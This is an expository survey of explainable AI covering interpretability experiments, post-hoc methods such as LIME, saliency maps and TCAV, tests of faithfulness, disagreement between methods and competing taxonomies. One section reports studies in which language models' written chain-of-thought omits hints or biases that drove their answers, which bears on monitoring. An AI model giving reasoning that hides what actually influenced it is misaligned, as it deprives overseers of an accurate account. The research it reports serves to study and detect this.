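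In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and either showed or hid its weights. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same flats with all eight features. Except for one unusual flat, the researchers chose flats for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions, so any differences on those flats between the four groups with a model came from how the researchers presented it. For each of 12 flats, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

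People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so the small, transparent model was easier to simulate. But they did not follow it more closely than other participants followed the eight-feature model, whose weights were hidden. On typical flats, participants with a model made better estimates than those without one, but they would have done even better by adopting its predictions.

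The last two flats tested whether people could catch a serious error. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One of these flats, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000. Participants who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

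In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices on their own before seeing the model, and seeing its weights made no significant difference to how well they corrected its errors. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted earlier participants from the odd features of the flat, so they tested another 800 people using only the two-feature model. Without a warning, people who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the errors. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference was no longer significant. Further analysis of the first two experiments is consistent with this explanation, since people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the least accurate estimates on typical flats.

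These experiments covered only one task and one type of model. The participants were lay people paid a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to be careful. Doctors or judges might behave differently. The results still count against the assumption that people who can simulate a model will also notice when it is wrong.

Transparency did help the researchers, however. They could design the trap because they saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they write that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. The pneumonia team had found the asthma problem in much the same way. In both projects, transparency helped people who were looking for faults in a model. The participants in the New York flat price study were instead judging one case after another, and seeing the weights sometimes made them worse at it.

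## When does an explanation made after training count as a good one?

Nobody can work through ResNet by hand, so a person who wants to know why it labelled a photograph "great white shark" needs a post-hoc method. These methods nearly always return an explanation, whether the model is good or faulty, and some return much the same explanation after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers. Researchers therefore need to check the explanation as well as the model, but they disagree about which checks count.

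### Four post-hoc methods

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate model to a black box's behaviour around one prediction. To explain how a classifier labelled a text, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words missing and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, with one weight per word. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit:

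influence of a copy = exp(−D²/σ²)

Here D is the copy's distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the influence falls as the distance grows. The user limits the sum to a few words, such as ten, and their weights form the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words. It needs only the black box's outputs, so it works with any classifier. However, a list of patches cannot show that a model labels photographs "retro" because the whole picture is sepia-toned.

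A gradient saliency map shows how sensitive a category's score is to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the fact that even a very complicated score S is nearly a weighted sum close to a given image:

S(image) ≈ w · image + b

The weights w are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel value. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, computes them all. The map shows the size of each derivative and ignores its sign. For ResNet's 150,528 input numbers, it would keep the largest of the three colour channels' derivative sizes at each position, which leaves 50,176 points of varying brightness. A bright point means that a small change there would alter the score a lot, but not that the pixel raised the score.

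In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactuals, such as telling the refused applicant that she would have got her loan with 25% credit use. They argue that such statements let people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time without learning the system's internal logic. They note that several counterfactuals may help more than the one with the smallest change, because some facts about a person are easier to change than others.

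The fourth method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. She collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations in one layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v at right angles to its boundary points towards "striped". For each zebra photograph, the method computes how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

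sensitivity = (gradient of the zebra score) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity, so 80 out of 100 would give 0.8. Even a meaningless collection of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

TCAV gives a global explanation of a whole category, while the other three methods explain single predictions. Its explanations use concepts that the user chooses. A concept need not match any single variable in the layer, since v can combine all of them.

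### A surrogate worked by hand

LIME and saliency maps both replace a complicated function with a weighted sum that is accurate near one input. A function small enough to check by hand shows what this involves. Let the black box be

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂

and let the prediction to explain be f(1, 1) = 1. While x₂ stays at 1, raising x₁ by some amount raises the product by the same amount, and the reverse holds for x₂. The surrogate is therefore

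g(x₁, x₂) = 1 + (x₁ − 1) + (x₂ − 1) = x₁ + x₂ − 1

Subtracting one from the other gives the exact error, f − g = (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1).

| Input | Black box f | Surrogate g | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| (3, 3) | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The surrogate gives both inputs a weight of 1, which is accurate only near (1, 1). A surrogate fitted at (3, 3) would be 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 9, with weights three times as large. No pair of weights is right everywhere, because the effect of each input depends on the other. Distance alone does not determine the error, since the surrogate fitted at (1, 1) is exact wherever one input equals 1, as the last row shows.

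A person who receives only the weights cannot tell how accurately they describe the model's behavior. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can estimate this by measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies, and can report the result with the explanation.

### Completeness against interpretability

Gilpin and colleagues consider an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. By this standard, "the output is about 1" is a poor explanation of f, the surrogate is a better one, and the formula x₁ · x₂ is perfect. In this toy case the perfect explanation is also short, unlike a printout of ResNet's weights.

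They advise judging a method along the whole curve between maximum interpretability and maximum completeness. With LIME, a researcher could limit the surrogate to 1, 5, 20 and then 100 words and measure its accuracy each time. One method might be best at five words and another at 100.

Gilpin and colleagues also consider it unethical to increase people's trust in a system with a simplified description if those people cannot understand the description's limits. They consider it even worse to use a description optimised to hide the system's undesirable features.

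Gilpin and colleagues cite Herman's argument that people favour simpler descriptions when they rate explanations. Researchers who measure interpretability by asking people which explanations they find better may therefore end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

### Faithful or merely convincing

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Many papers had conflated the two. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because she has no reason to doubt it.

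Some researchers conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas and make better decisions, even though every explanation would be false. The example is extreme, but any link between how good explanations look and how often the model is right would have some of this effect.

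Researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness without human judges by deleting the words it ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. Such erasure tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently. This assumption fails for a function that returns the product of two inputs. At (1, 1), setting either input to zero removes the entire output, so the test gives each input full credit for the same result.

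Jacovi and Goldberg also apply their standard to models that are supposedly interpretable by design. Attention weights control how much each word contributes to a network's next step. Some researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on the explanation's faithfulness.

They do not expect any method to pass perfectly. An explanation that simplifies a model loses information, so a critic can always find an input where the two diverge. They therefore propose measuring the degree of faithfulness for particular tasks or regions of the input. The surrogate g would score high near (1, 1) and low near (3, 3).

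### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test an explanation method on a model when they already know which features it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers on book and DVD reviews, limiting them to at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME works on models of that kind, but a linear surrogate can approximate them more easily than it can a deep network.

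Another test of LIME used a deliberately bad classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies with 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new pictures it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

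Snow is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf, so LIME's explanation would have scored poorly if people had rated how sensible it seemed. It was useful because it accurately showed that the model relied on that bad reason. However, every student saw the explanations in the second round, so some may have noticed the snow simply because they looked at the pictures again.

Kim and colleagues used the same approach to compare methods. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they removed the captions and measured how much accuracy each network kept. For cabs, all the networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this result.

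They also showed saliency maps for two of the networks to 50 people recruited online, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants got the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment did not test separately whether the maps were faithful and whether people could read them. Participants also did not see TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that people would have understood those better.

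### Maps of networks that know nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised a test that does not require knowing the correct explanation. If a saliency map depends on what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

The first check replaces the trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. The researchers trained each new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but such a network does no better than chance on new images. Both checks compare the resulting saliency maps with those of the properly trained network.

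As the researchers randomised the network's weights, plain gradient maps changed substantially, and so did those of GradCAM, a method that uses the gradients at a late layer of the network. Both methods therefore passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, failed for the same reason.

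Two other methods gave mixed results because they multiply the gradient by the input image. In maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the category, no longer matched those in the original map. A person looking at the picture could easily have missed this. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

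Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, note that sensitivity to the model's weights is necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient. A program that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass a sensitivity check, since new weights would produce new noise.

Failing a check may also be weaker evidence against a method than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the first check depends on the images. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures. Its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. One likely reason the images matter is that in a photograph of a single bird, the bird is the only thing to highlight, whatever the network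 has learned. The original failures are still a good reason not to judge a map by eye, but a weaker reason to reject a method for every kind of image.

### When methods disagree

Several methods can explain the same prediction and give different answers. This can happen even when none of them has made a mistake. At the input (3, 1), the product function gives 3. Its gradient is 1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, so x₂ appears three times as important. A method called integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, here (0, 0), and multiplies the average by the input. This gives

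x₁: 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and x₂: 1 × 1.5 = 1.5

so the two inputs appear equally important. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in each input, while integrated gradients divides the output of 3 between them. A user who reads both results as "importance" will see a contradiction.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists to study how often explanation methods disagree in practice. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often met disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

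The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and four gradient-based methods on tables, news texts and images. One of their measures is the overlap between two methods' lists of the k most important features:

feature agreement = (number of features on both lists) / k

For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, k was set to 5, out of only seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, so the measure of overlap cannot fall below 0.6, and high values are weak evidence that the methods agree. Measures that take order into account are more informative. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the seven features were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, which means features high on one list tended to be low on the other.

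Disagreement was worse for news texts, where the lists held 11 words. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored segments or individual pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP both scored whole segments, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient-based methods that scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

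In a further study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations and chose which to rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third concerned which explanation fitted the person's intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the 14 people who had met such disagreements in their own work and answered a question about resolving them, 12 (86%) either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know what to do. This shows that the difficulty exists but is a poor guide to how common it is.

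*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can control when they train a model. Reducing disagreement could spare users some confusion, but methods can agree without being faithful to the model. For example, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM share a component, and both can give a clear picture of a bird for a network with random weights.

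### Does a language model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Many large language models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like a more direct explanation. The text is fluent and easy to follow, so it tends to be plausible, but it may not describe what produced the answer.

A common test adds a known influence to the prompt and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answers a multiple-choice question normally. The researchers then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain option, which they choose at random from those the model did not pick. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a full account of the reasoning should mention the hint. The study used three sets of questions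 and three fairly small models, with about three to eight billion parameters each.

Suppose a model switches its answer on 30 questions out of 100 and mentions the professor in 12 of those 30 cases. The usual faithfulness score would be 12/30, or 40%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes this way of counting. Written reasoning leaves things out, so it may omit the hint and still be faithful in what it includes. A model may also mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. Some switches could also be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts.

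*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also give unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions, without planted hints. In one form, the reasoning never mentions a systematic bias that affects the answer. For example, a model biased towards "yes" might say "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, and give plausible reasons each time. In the other form, the model solves a hard problem with a clearly illogical shortcut. Models trained to reason at length before answering were generally more faithful than others but still showed both problems.

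Other researchers cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, as *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts. If damaging the reasoning does not change the answer, the model probably did not depend on that reasoning. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a percentage from one test does not carry over to another. It also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, because reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out key factors that a person checking the model would need to know.

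Together, these studies show that written reasoning is an incomplete record of what influenced a model's answer. Reading it can reveal faults that appear in it, but if the text doesn't mention a bias, that is poor evidence that the bias had no influence.

### Three levels of evaluation

The tests so far differ in whether they involve people and how realistic the task is. Doshi-Velez and Kim use these differences to define three levels of evaluation.

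Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the people who will use them, as they do their real work. For a diagnostic model, researchers would measure whether doctors make better diagnoses with the explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the benefit with that of explanations written by other people. Such studies give the strongest evidence that a system works as intended, but they are slow and expensive.

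Human-grounded evaluation, such as the husky experiment, uses simpler tasks, often with lay people. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say what change would make the model give a different output. This level suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under time pressure.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses a measurable proxy for an explanation's quality, such as the number of rules it contains or its sensitivity to random weights, and involves no people. It costs little and makes sense when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical. Because the proxy is useful only if there is evidence that it tracks understanding, Doshi-Velez and Kim think this kind of evaluation works best after studies with people have validated the type of model or measure.

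Jacovi and Goldberg's argument limits what the more realistic levels of evaluation can prove. Their system of highlighted commas could pass an application-grounded test because it would help users. Showing that explanations are true requires a test on the model, since a study of doctors can only show that they are useful. Someone who must justify a decision in court needs evidence that the explanation is both useful and true.

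### Twelve properties and how often researchers measure them

Nauta and colleagues argue that explainability is not binary. They grouped the qualities that earlier authors wanted explanations to have into twelve, which they call the Co-12 properties.

| Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the explanation is faithful to the model |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
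| Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | Whether it shows why one result occurred instead of another |
| Covariate complexity | Whether people can understand the features it uses |
| Compactness | How short it is |
| Composition | Its format and organisation |
| Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about certainty |
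| Context | Whether it suits the user's needs |
| Coherence | Whether it fits what people already know and believe |
| Controllability | Whether the user can adjust or correct it |

Correctness corresponds to faithfulness, and coherence to plausibility. Nauta and colleagues insist on measuring correctness and coherence separately. In their example of the husky classifier, an explanation that highlights the snow has high correctness but low coherence.

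They then examined 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method at 12 leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable. About 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a study with users. Only 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

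Among the papers with measurements, 73 measured only one of the twelve properties, often coherence. Many researchers were therefore checking whether explanations agreed with human expectations, but not whether they agreed with the model. The share of papers that relied only on anecdotes was already falling during those years. The count also predates most work on explaining large language models.

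No explanation can score highly on all twelve properties in every case. Completeness and compactness conflict most directly, and Nauta and colleagues say that designers need to balance them. How much they conflict depends on the model. If ten features account for 95% of a prediction, a list of ten is both short and nearly complete. If a thousand features contribute equally, a list of ten covers 1% of the effect, and covering half of it takes 500 entries. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that no user could follow such an explanation, even if they could inspect every weight. A shorter explanation would need larger units that people recognise, such as stripes instead of pixels, but the model's own variables may not correspond to such units.

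## How are approaches to explanation classified, and why do the schemes disagree?

Researchers publish hundreds of papers on explainable AI each year, so many surveys offer a taxonomy, which sorts explanation methods into named classes. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) mentions six papers with taxonomies from 2021 alone. These taxonomies often disagree. For example, TCAV, which can give explanations in terms of stripes instead of pixels, is listed as a "concept model" in one survey and a "meta-explanation" in another.

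Some of this is harmless. A class answers a question about a method, and the surveys ask different questions.

### What the schemes sort by

Gilpin and colleagues sort methods by what they explain. Methods that explain a network's processing, such as LIME, must reduce billions of operations to something a person can follow, using either a proxy model (also called a surrogate) or a saliency map. Methods that explain a network's representation examine a whole layer, a single unit, or a direction in the space of activations. TCAV, for example, finds the direction that represents a concept.

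A third class, explanation-producing systems, contains networks built to be easier to explain. Some learn from human-written explanations to add a "because" sentence to their answers. Gilpin and colleagues put disentangled representations in this class too, since designers can train a network so that individual variables describe meaningful and independent properties.

A method's class affects how researchers can test it. They can compare a proxy model's behaviour with that of the original, and test a disentangled representation on artificial data with known factors, such as dSprites. When a system explains itself, any test of the explanation also tests the system, so if the explanation seems unreasonable, either could be at fault. Gilpin and colleagues found far fewer methods for explaining representations than for the other two purposes, and suspected this was because such methods are hard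 to evaluate.

According to Gilpin and colleagues' summary, Guidotti and colleagues first classify methods by the problem the user wants to solve. The user may want to explain a black box as a whole, explain one of its outcomes, inspect it, or design a transparent model instead. A decision tree that imitates an entire network explains the model, while LIME explains an outcome. One way to inspect a model is to shuffle applicants' incomes and see how much its errors grow. Rudin's short rule list for predicting arrests is a transparent design. Guidotti and colleagues then subdivide the methods by the type of explanation, the type of black box and the type of input data. Their list of problems combines scope (global or local) with stage (ante-hoc or post-hoc).

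Other surveys treat stage and scope as separate distinctions and add a third, applicability. A model-agnostic method works with any model because it needs only the inputs and outputs. A model-specific method needs a certain kind of model or access to the model's internals, as gradient saliency maps do. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP both calculate Shapley values, but *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) lists KernelSHAP as model-agnostic and TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of decision trees, as model-specific.

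The longest list of questions comes from Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*. They describe a method along more than 30 dimensions in five groups:

- functional, such as the type of prediction problem and the scope
- operational, such as how much background knowledge the user needs
- usability, such as whether the explanation feels natural to the person who receives it
- safety, such as robustness and security
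- validation, such as the user studies that tested the method

Sokol and Flach supply a completed sheet for LIME as an example. Their dimensions also have intermediate values, such as "cohort", which covers a group of cases and falls between local and global. Speith objects that a scheme this large no longer gives an overview, though he accepts that they meant it as a list of attributes, not a taxonomy. Even if every question had a yes-or-no answer, 30 questions would allow 2³⁰, or more than a billion, different descriptions.

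### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, which he chose as representative of the field without searching it systematically. He found four approaches.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) sorts methods mainly by how they get information out of a model. Some methods change the input slightly and observe the response ("local perturbations"). Others use the model's internal structure ("leveraging structure"). The paper also has a class for "meta-explanations", which combine many explanations to find general patterns. Its example is SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. For a classifier that recognised horses, SpRAy produced four groups, and in two of them the classifier was relying on a copyright tag in the photograph.

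McDermid and colleagues sort explanation methods by the result the user receives, which can be importance scores for each input, a surrogate model, or examples. Five papers take what Speith calls the conceptual approach, describing each method along several separate dimensions, including stage, scope and applicability.

The remaining four papers mix these approaches in one tree. The upper branches divide ante-hoc from post-hoc methods, and model-agnostic from model-specific ones. The bottom level has roughly four classes: explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation.

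Classifying methods by how they function helps someone inventing a new one, while classifying them by result helps someone choosing a method for a product, who usually knows what kind of explanation the users need. Speith recommends the mixed approach to newcomers because it combines the most important distinctions. But he warns that its tree is highly misleading, a problem that newcomers are the least able to notice.

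### One method, several classes

The table shows how four of the surveys classify some well-known methods, according to Speith. A dash means he found no classification of the method in that survey. Angelov and colleagues, like Belle and Papantonis, use the mixed approach.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
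| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance (perturbation) | Surrogate |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | Leveraging structure |
| Integrated gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient) | Local perturbations |
| Counterfactuals | – | Local explanation | Example | – |

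Two of LIME's three labels mean the same thing, since "simplification" here is another name for building a surrogate. LIME fits both the surrogate and feature importance classes because it builds a surrogate whose weights the user reads as the importance of each word. Counterfactuals can also belong to two classes. The statement that an applicant would have got her loan with 25% credit use is local because it concerns one decision, and it is an example because it describes an imaginary applicant whom the bank would have accepted.

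TCAV's two classes, concept model and meta-explanation, have less in common. "Concept model" refers to what the explanation is made of. Speith describes meta-explanation as work on other methods' explanations instead of on the model itself. This fits SpRAy but not TCAV, which uses the network's own activations and gradients. Samek and Müller use "meta-explanation" more broadly, to include attempts to explain a network's inner variables through concepts that people know.

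The last two columns seem to swap DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. DeepLIFT compares the activations for an input with those for a reference input, then passes the differences back through the network to give each input feature its share of the change in output. McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and integrated gradients as gradient-based, while Samek and Müller class integrated gradients under perturbations.

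The two surveys draw the boundary of "perturbation" in different places. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change ε in an input:

gradient for x₂ ≈ [f(x₁, x₂ + ε) − f(x₁, x₂)] / ε

For the function f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (3, 1), raising x₂ by 0.01 raises the output from 3 to 3.03, and 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. Calculus gives the same answer from the formula alone, so this number can come from either perturbing the input or using the function's structure. Samek and Müller count gradients as a way of studying local changes, and reserve "leveraging structure" for methods that pass other quantities back through the layers. McDermid and colleagues separate gradients from perturbations. DeepLIFT's comparison with a reference input can then be classed as a large perturbation.

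The boundary is hard to apply consistently. Speith gives examining gradients as a popular example of Samek and Müller's structure class, but they file gradient methods under perturbations. Samek and Müller themselves discuss SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, next to LIME in their section on surrogates. They add that it could also count as a gradient-based method, and discuss the same averaging again under perturbations.

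In none of these five cases do the surveys disagree about what the method computes.

### Mixed levels and ambiguous words

Much of the trouble comes from the bottom row of the mixed tree, where each class is based on a different criterion. "Simplification" describes how a method gets its explanation, "feature relevance" what the explanation contains, "visual" how it looks, and "local" how much of the model it covers. A single method can therefore fit several classes, and Speith thinks LIME could plausibly go in all four. LIME builds a surrogate model, its weights show feature relevance, it can highlight patches of an image, and it explains one prediction.

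Drawing these classes as separate boxes suggests that a method can belong to only one of them. Speith names Minh and colleagues' paper, one of the four mixed papers, as a notable exception because it explicitly says that a method can belong to more than one. Separate boxes can also lead to mistakes. Angelov and colleagues, and Belle and Papantonis, show visual and local explanations only under model-agnostic methods, but a gradient saliency map is visual, local and model-specific.

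Some methods would fit more than one category even in a scheme that used a single criterion. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) groups post-hoc methods by mechanism, and describes SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, as combining two mechanisms, hiding parts of the input and fitting a surrogate. Combined labels can help, as when Burkart and Huber's *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) files LIME under "local surrogates", which gives both its scope (local) and its result (a surrogate).

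Ambiguous terms add to the confusion. Readers could easily take "explanation by simplification" to mean simplifying the original model, which Arrieta and colleagues, whose survey uses the mixed approach, class separately as "architecture modification". Speith avoids calling ante-hoc models "transparent" because the word could also describe a black box whose weights are all public. According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), "interpretable machine learning technique" often refers to ways of explaining models that are not interpretable.

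In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues (2021) write that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow "even for us". They also claim that review papers have "universally failed" to separate explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. That is too harsh on the eleven papers Speith examined, since the division between ante-hoc and post-hoc is one of the few things they have in common.

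### Testing a scheme with separate dimensions

Speith's remedy is to take the conceptual approach and add functioning and result as two more dimensions. Each method then gets an entry in every dimension, and some dimensions allow several entries. LIME would look like this:

| Dimension | LIME |
|---|---|
| Stage | Post-hoc |
| Applicability | Model-agnostic |
| Scope | Local |
| Functioning | Perturbations |
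| Result | Surrogate model and feature relevance |
| Output format | Mixed |
| Type of problem | Classification |
| Input data | Text, images, tables |

This resolves the conflict over how to classify LIME. "Surrogate" and "feature importance" both describe its results, and "perturbation" describes how it obtains them. "Local" and "visual" are compatible with these labels because they describe other aspects of the method.

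The scheme is less helpful for classifying DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Its separate dimensions do not define "perturbation" or "use of structure", so someone still has to decide which term applies to a gradient. Allowing both entries would avoid an argument but make the entries less informative.

Another weakness is that Speith assigns both counterfactuals and TCAV to feature relevance, although a counterfactual describes a changed input and TCAV gives a score for a concept the user chose. He admits that they differ in meaning and suggests subclasses based on the type of feature. McDermid and colleagues' label "example" seems at least as natural for counterfactuals.

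More dimensions also make the scheme harder to take in. Speith has four classes for functioning and three for results. If a method can belong to more than one class, these allow 2⁴ − 1 = 15 and 2³ − 1 = 7 combinations. A method can also be ante-hoc, post-hoc model-agnostic or post-hoc model-specific, and either local or global. This makes 3 × 2 × 15 × 7 = 630 possible descriptions, before counting output format, problem or data. Many would be empty, but the scheme still works better as an index than as an overview. Speith seems to see this, since he also proposes a searchable database of methods and guiding questions for choosing one. None of the main dimensions indicates whether an explanation is true, though he suggests adding faithfulness as a dimension because people need more faithful explanations when more is at stake.

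### Attempts at a common vocabulary

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) tried to merge the existing schemes. Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 70 surveys, collected their terms and identified synonyms. For example, earlier authors had also called model-agnostic methods "pedagogical" or "black-box", and model-specific ones "decompositional" or "white-box". Their own taxonomy follows the steps of building an explanation system. A designer first defines the problem, including the task and how interpretable the model is. The designer then chooses the properties of the "explanator", the component that produces the explanations, and finally the measures for evaluating it.

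They tested the scheme by classifying more than 50 methods. They call LIME a "corner case" because it both shows the importance of features and approximates the model's decision boundary.

Disentangled representations fit Schwalbe and Finzel's scheme less well. Following Gilpin and colleagues, the two list such representations under self-explaining models, which they define as models with additional outputs that explain a single prediction. But a disentangled representation is an intermediate step in the computation, not an additional output, and its variables are the same for every prediction rather than specific to one. One of their examples, the Semantic Bottleneck Network, is also not fully built to explain itself. Its designers take a trained network, insert a layer in which each variable corresponds to a concept, and then adjust the network around it. Schwalbe and Finzel acknowledge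 that this is closer to a post-hoc approach.

Schwalbe and Finzel put a related method, invertible interpretation networks, in another part of the taxonomy, alongside TCAV as a way of explaining the "inner representation". These networks translate a trained network's activations into a disentangled representation and can translate them back without loss. Disentanglement is a property of a set of variables, and designers can train a network to have it or look for it in one that is already trained. A taxonomy that places disentanglement only under ante-hoc methods therefore misses some of the work on it.

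In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) started instead with terminology. They invited 18 experts to a public meeting and drew on eight fields, including law, sociology, healthcare and machine learning. They found that "transparent" means different things to different professions. In EU law it refers to meaningful information about a system's logic, while engineers tend to think of models that people can take apart or simulate. The paper compares this to how an engineer would think of a car's pistons, and a legislator of what the driver knows about starting, steering and stopping.

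Their definition of interpretability comes from mathematical logic, where an interpretation translates one theory into another while keeping every theorem valid. In their view, an AI system is interpretable if people can translate its workings and results into understandable language without affecting the system's validity. In some cases they also allow approximations that preserve validity as far as possible. The definition therefore covers LIME as well as a short rule list, but it does not specify how much error is acceptable.

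Even this careful attempt describes existing usage inconsistently. In their introduction, Graziani and colleagues cite a paper by Lipton as using "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, but in their review of earlier work they cite the same paper among those that clearly distinguish the two.

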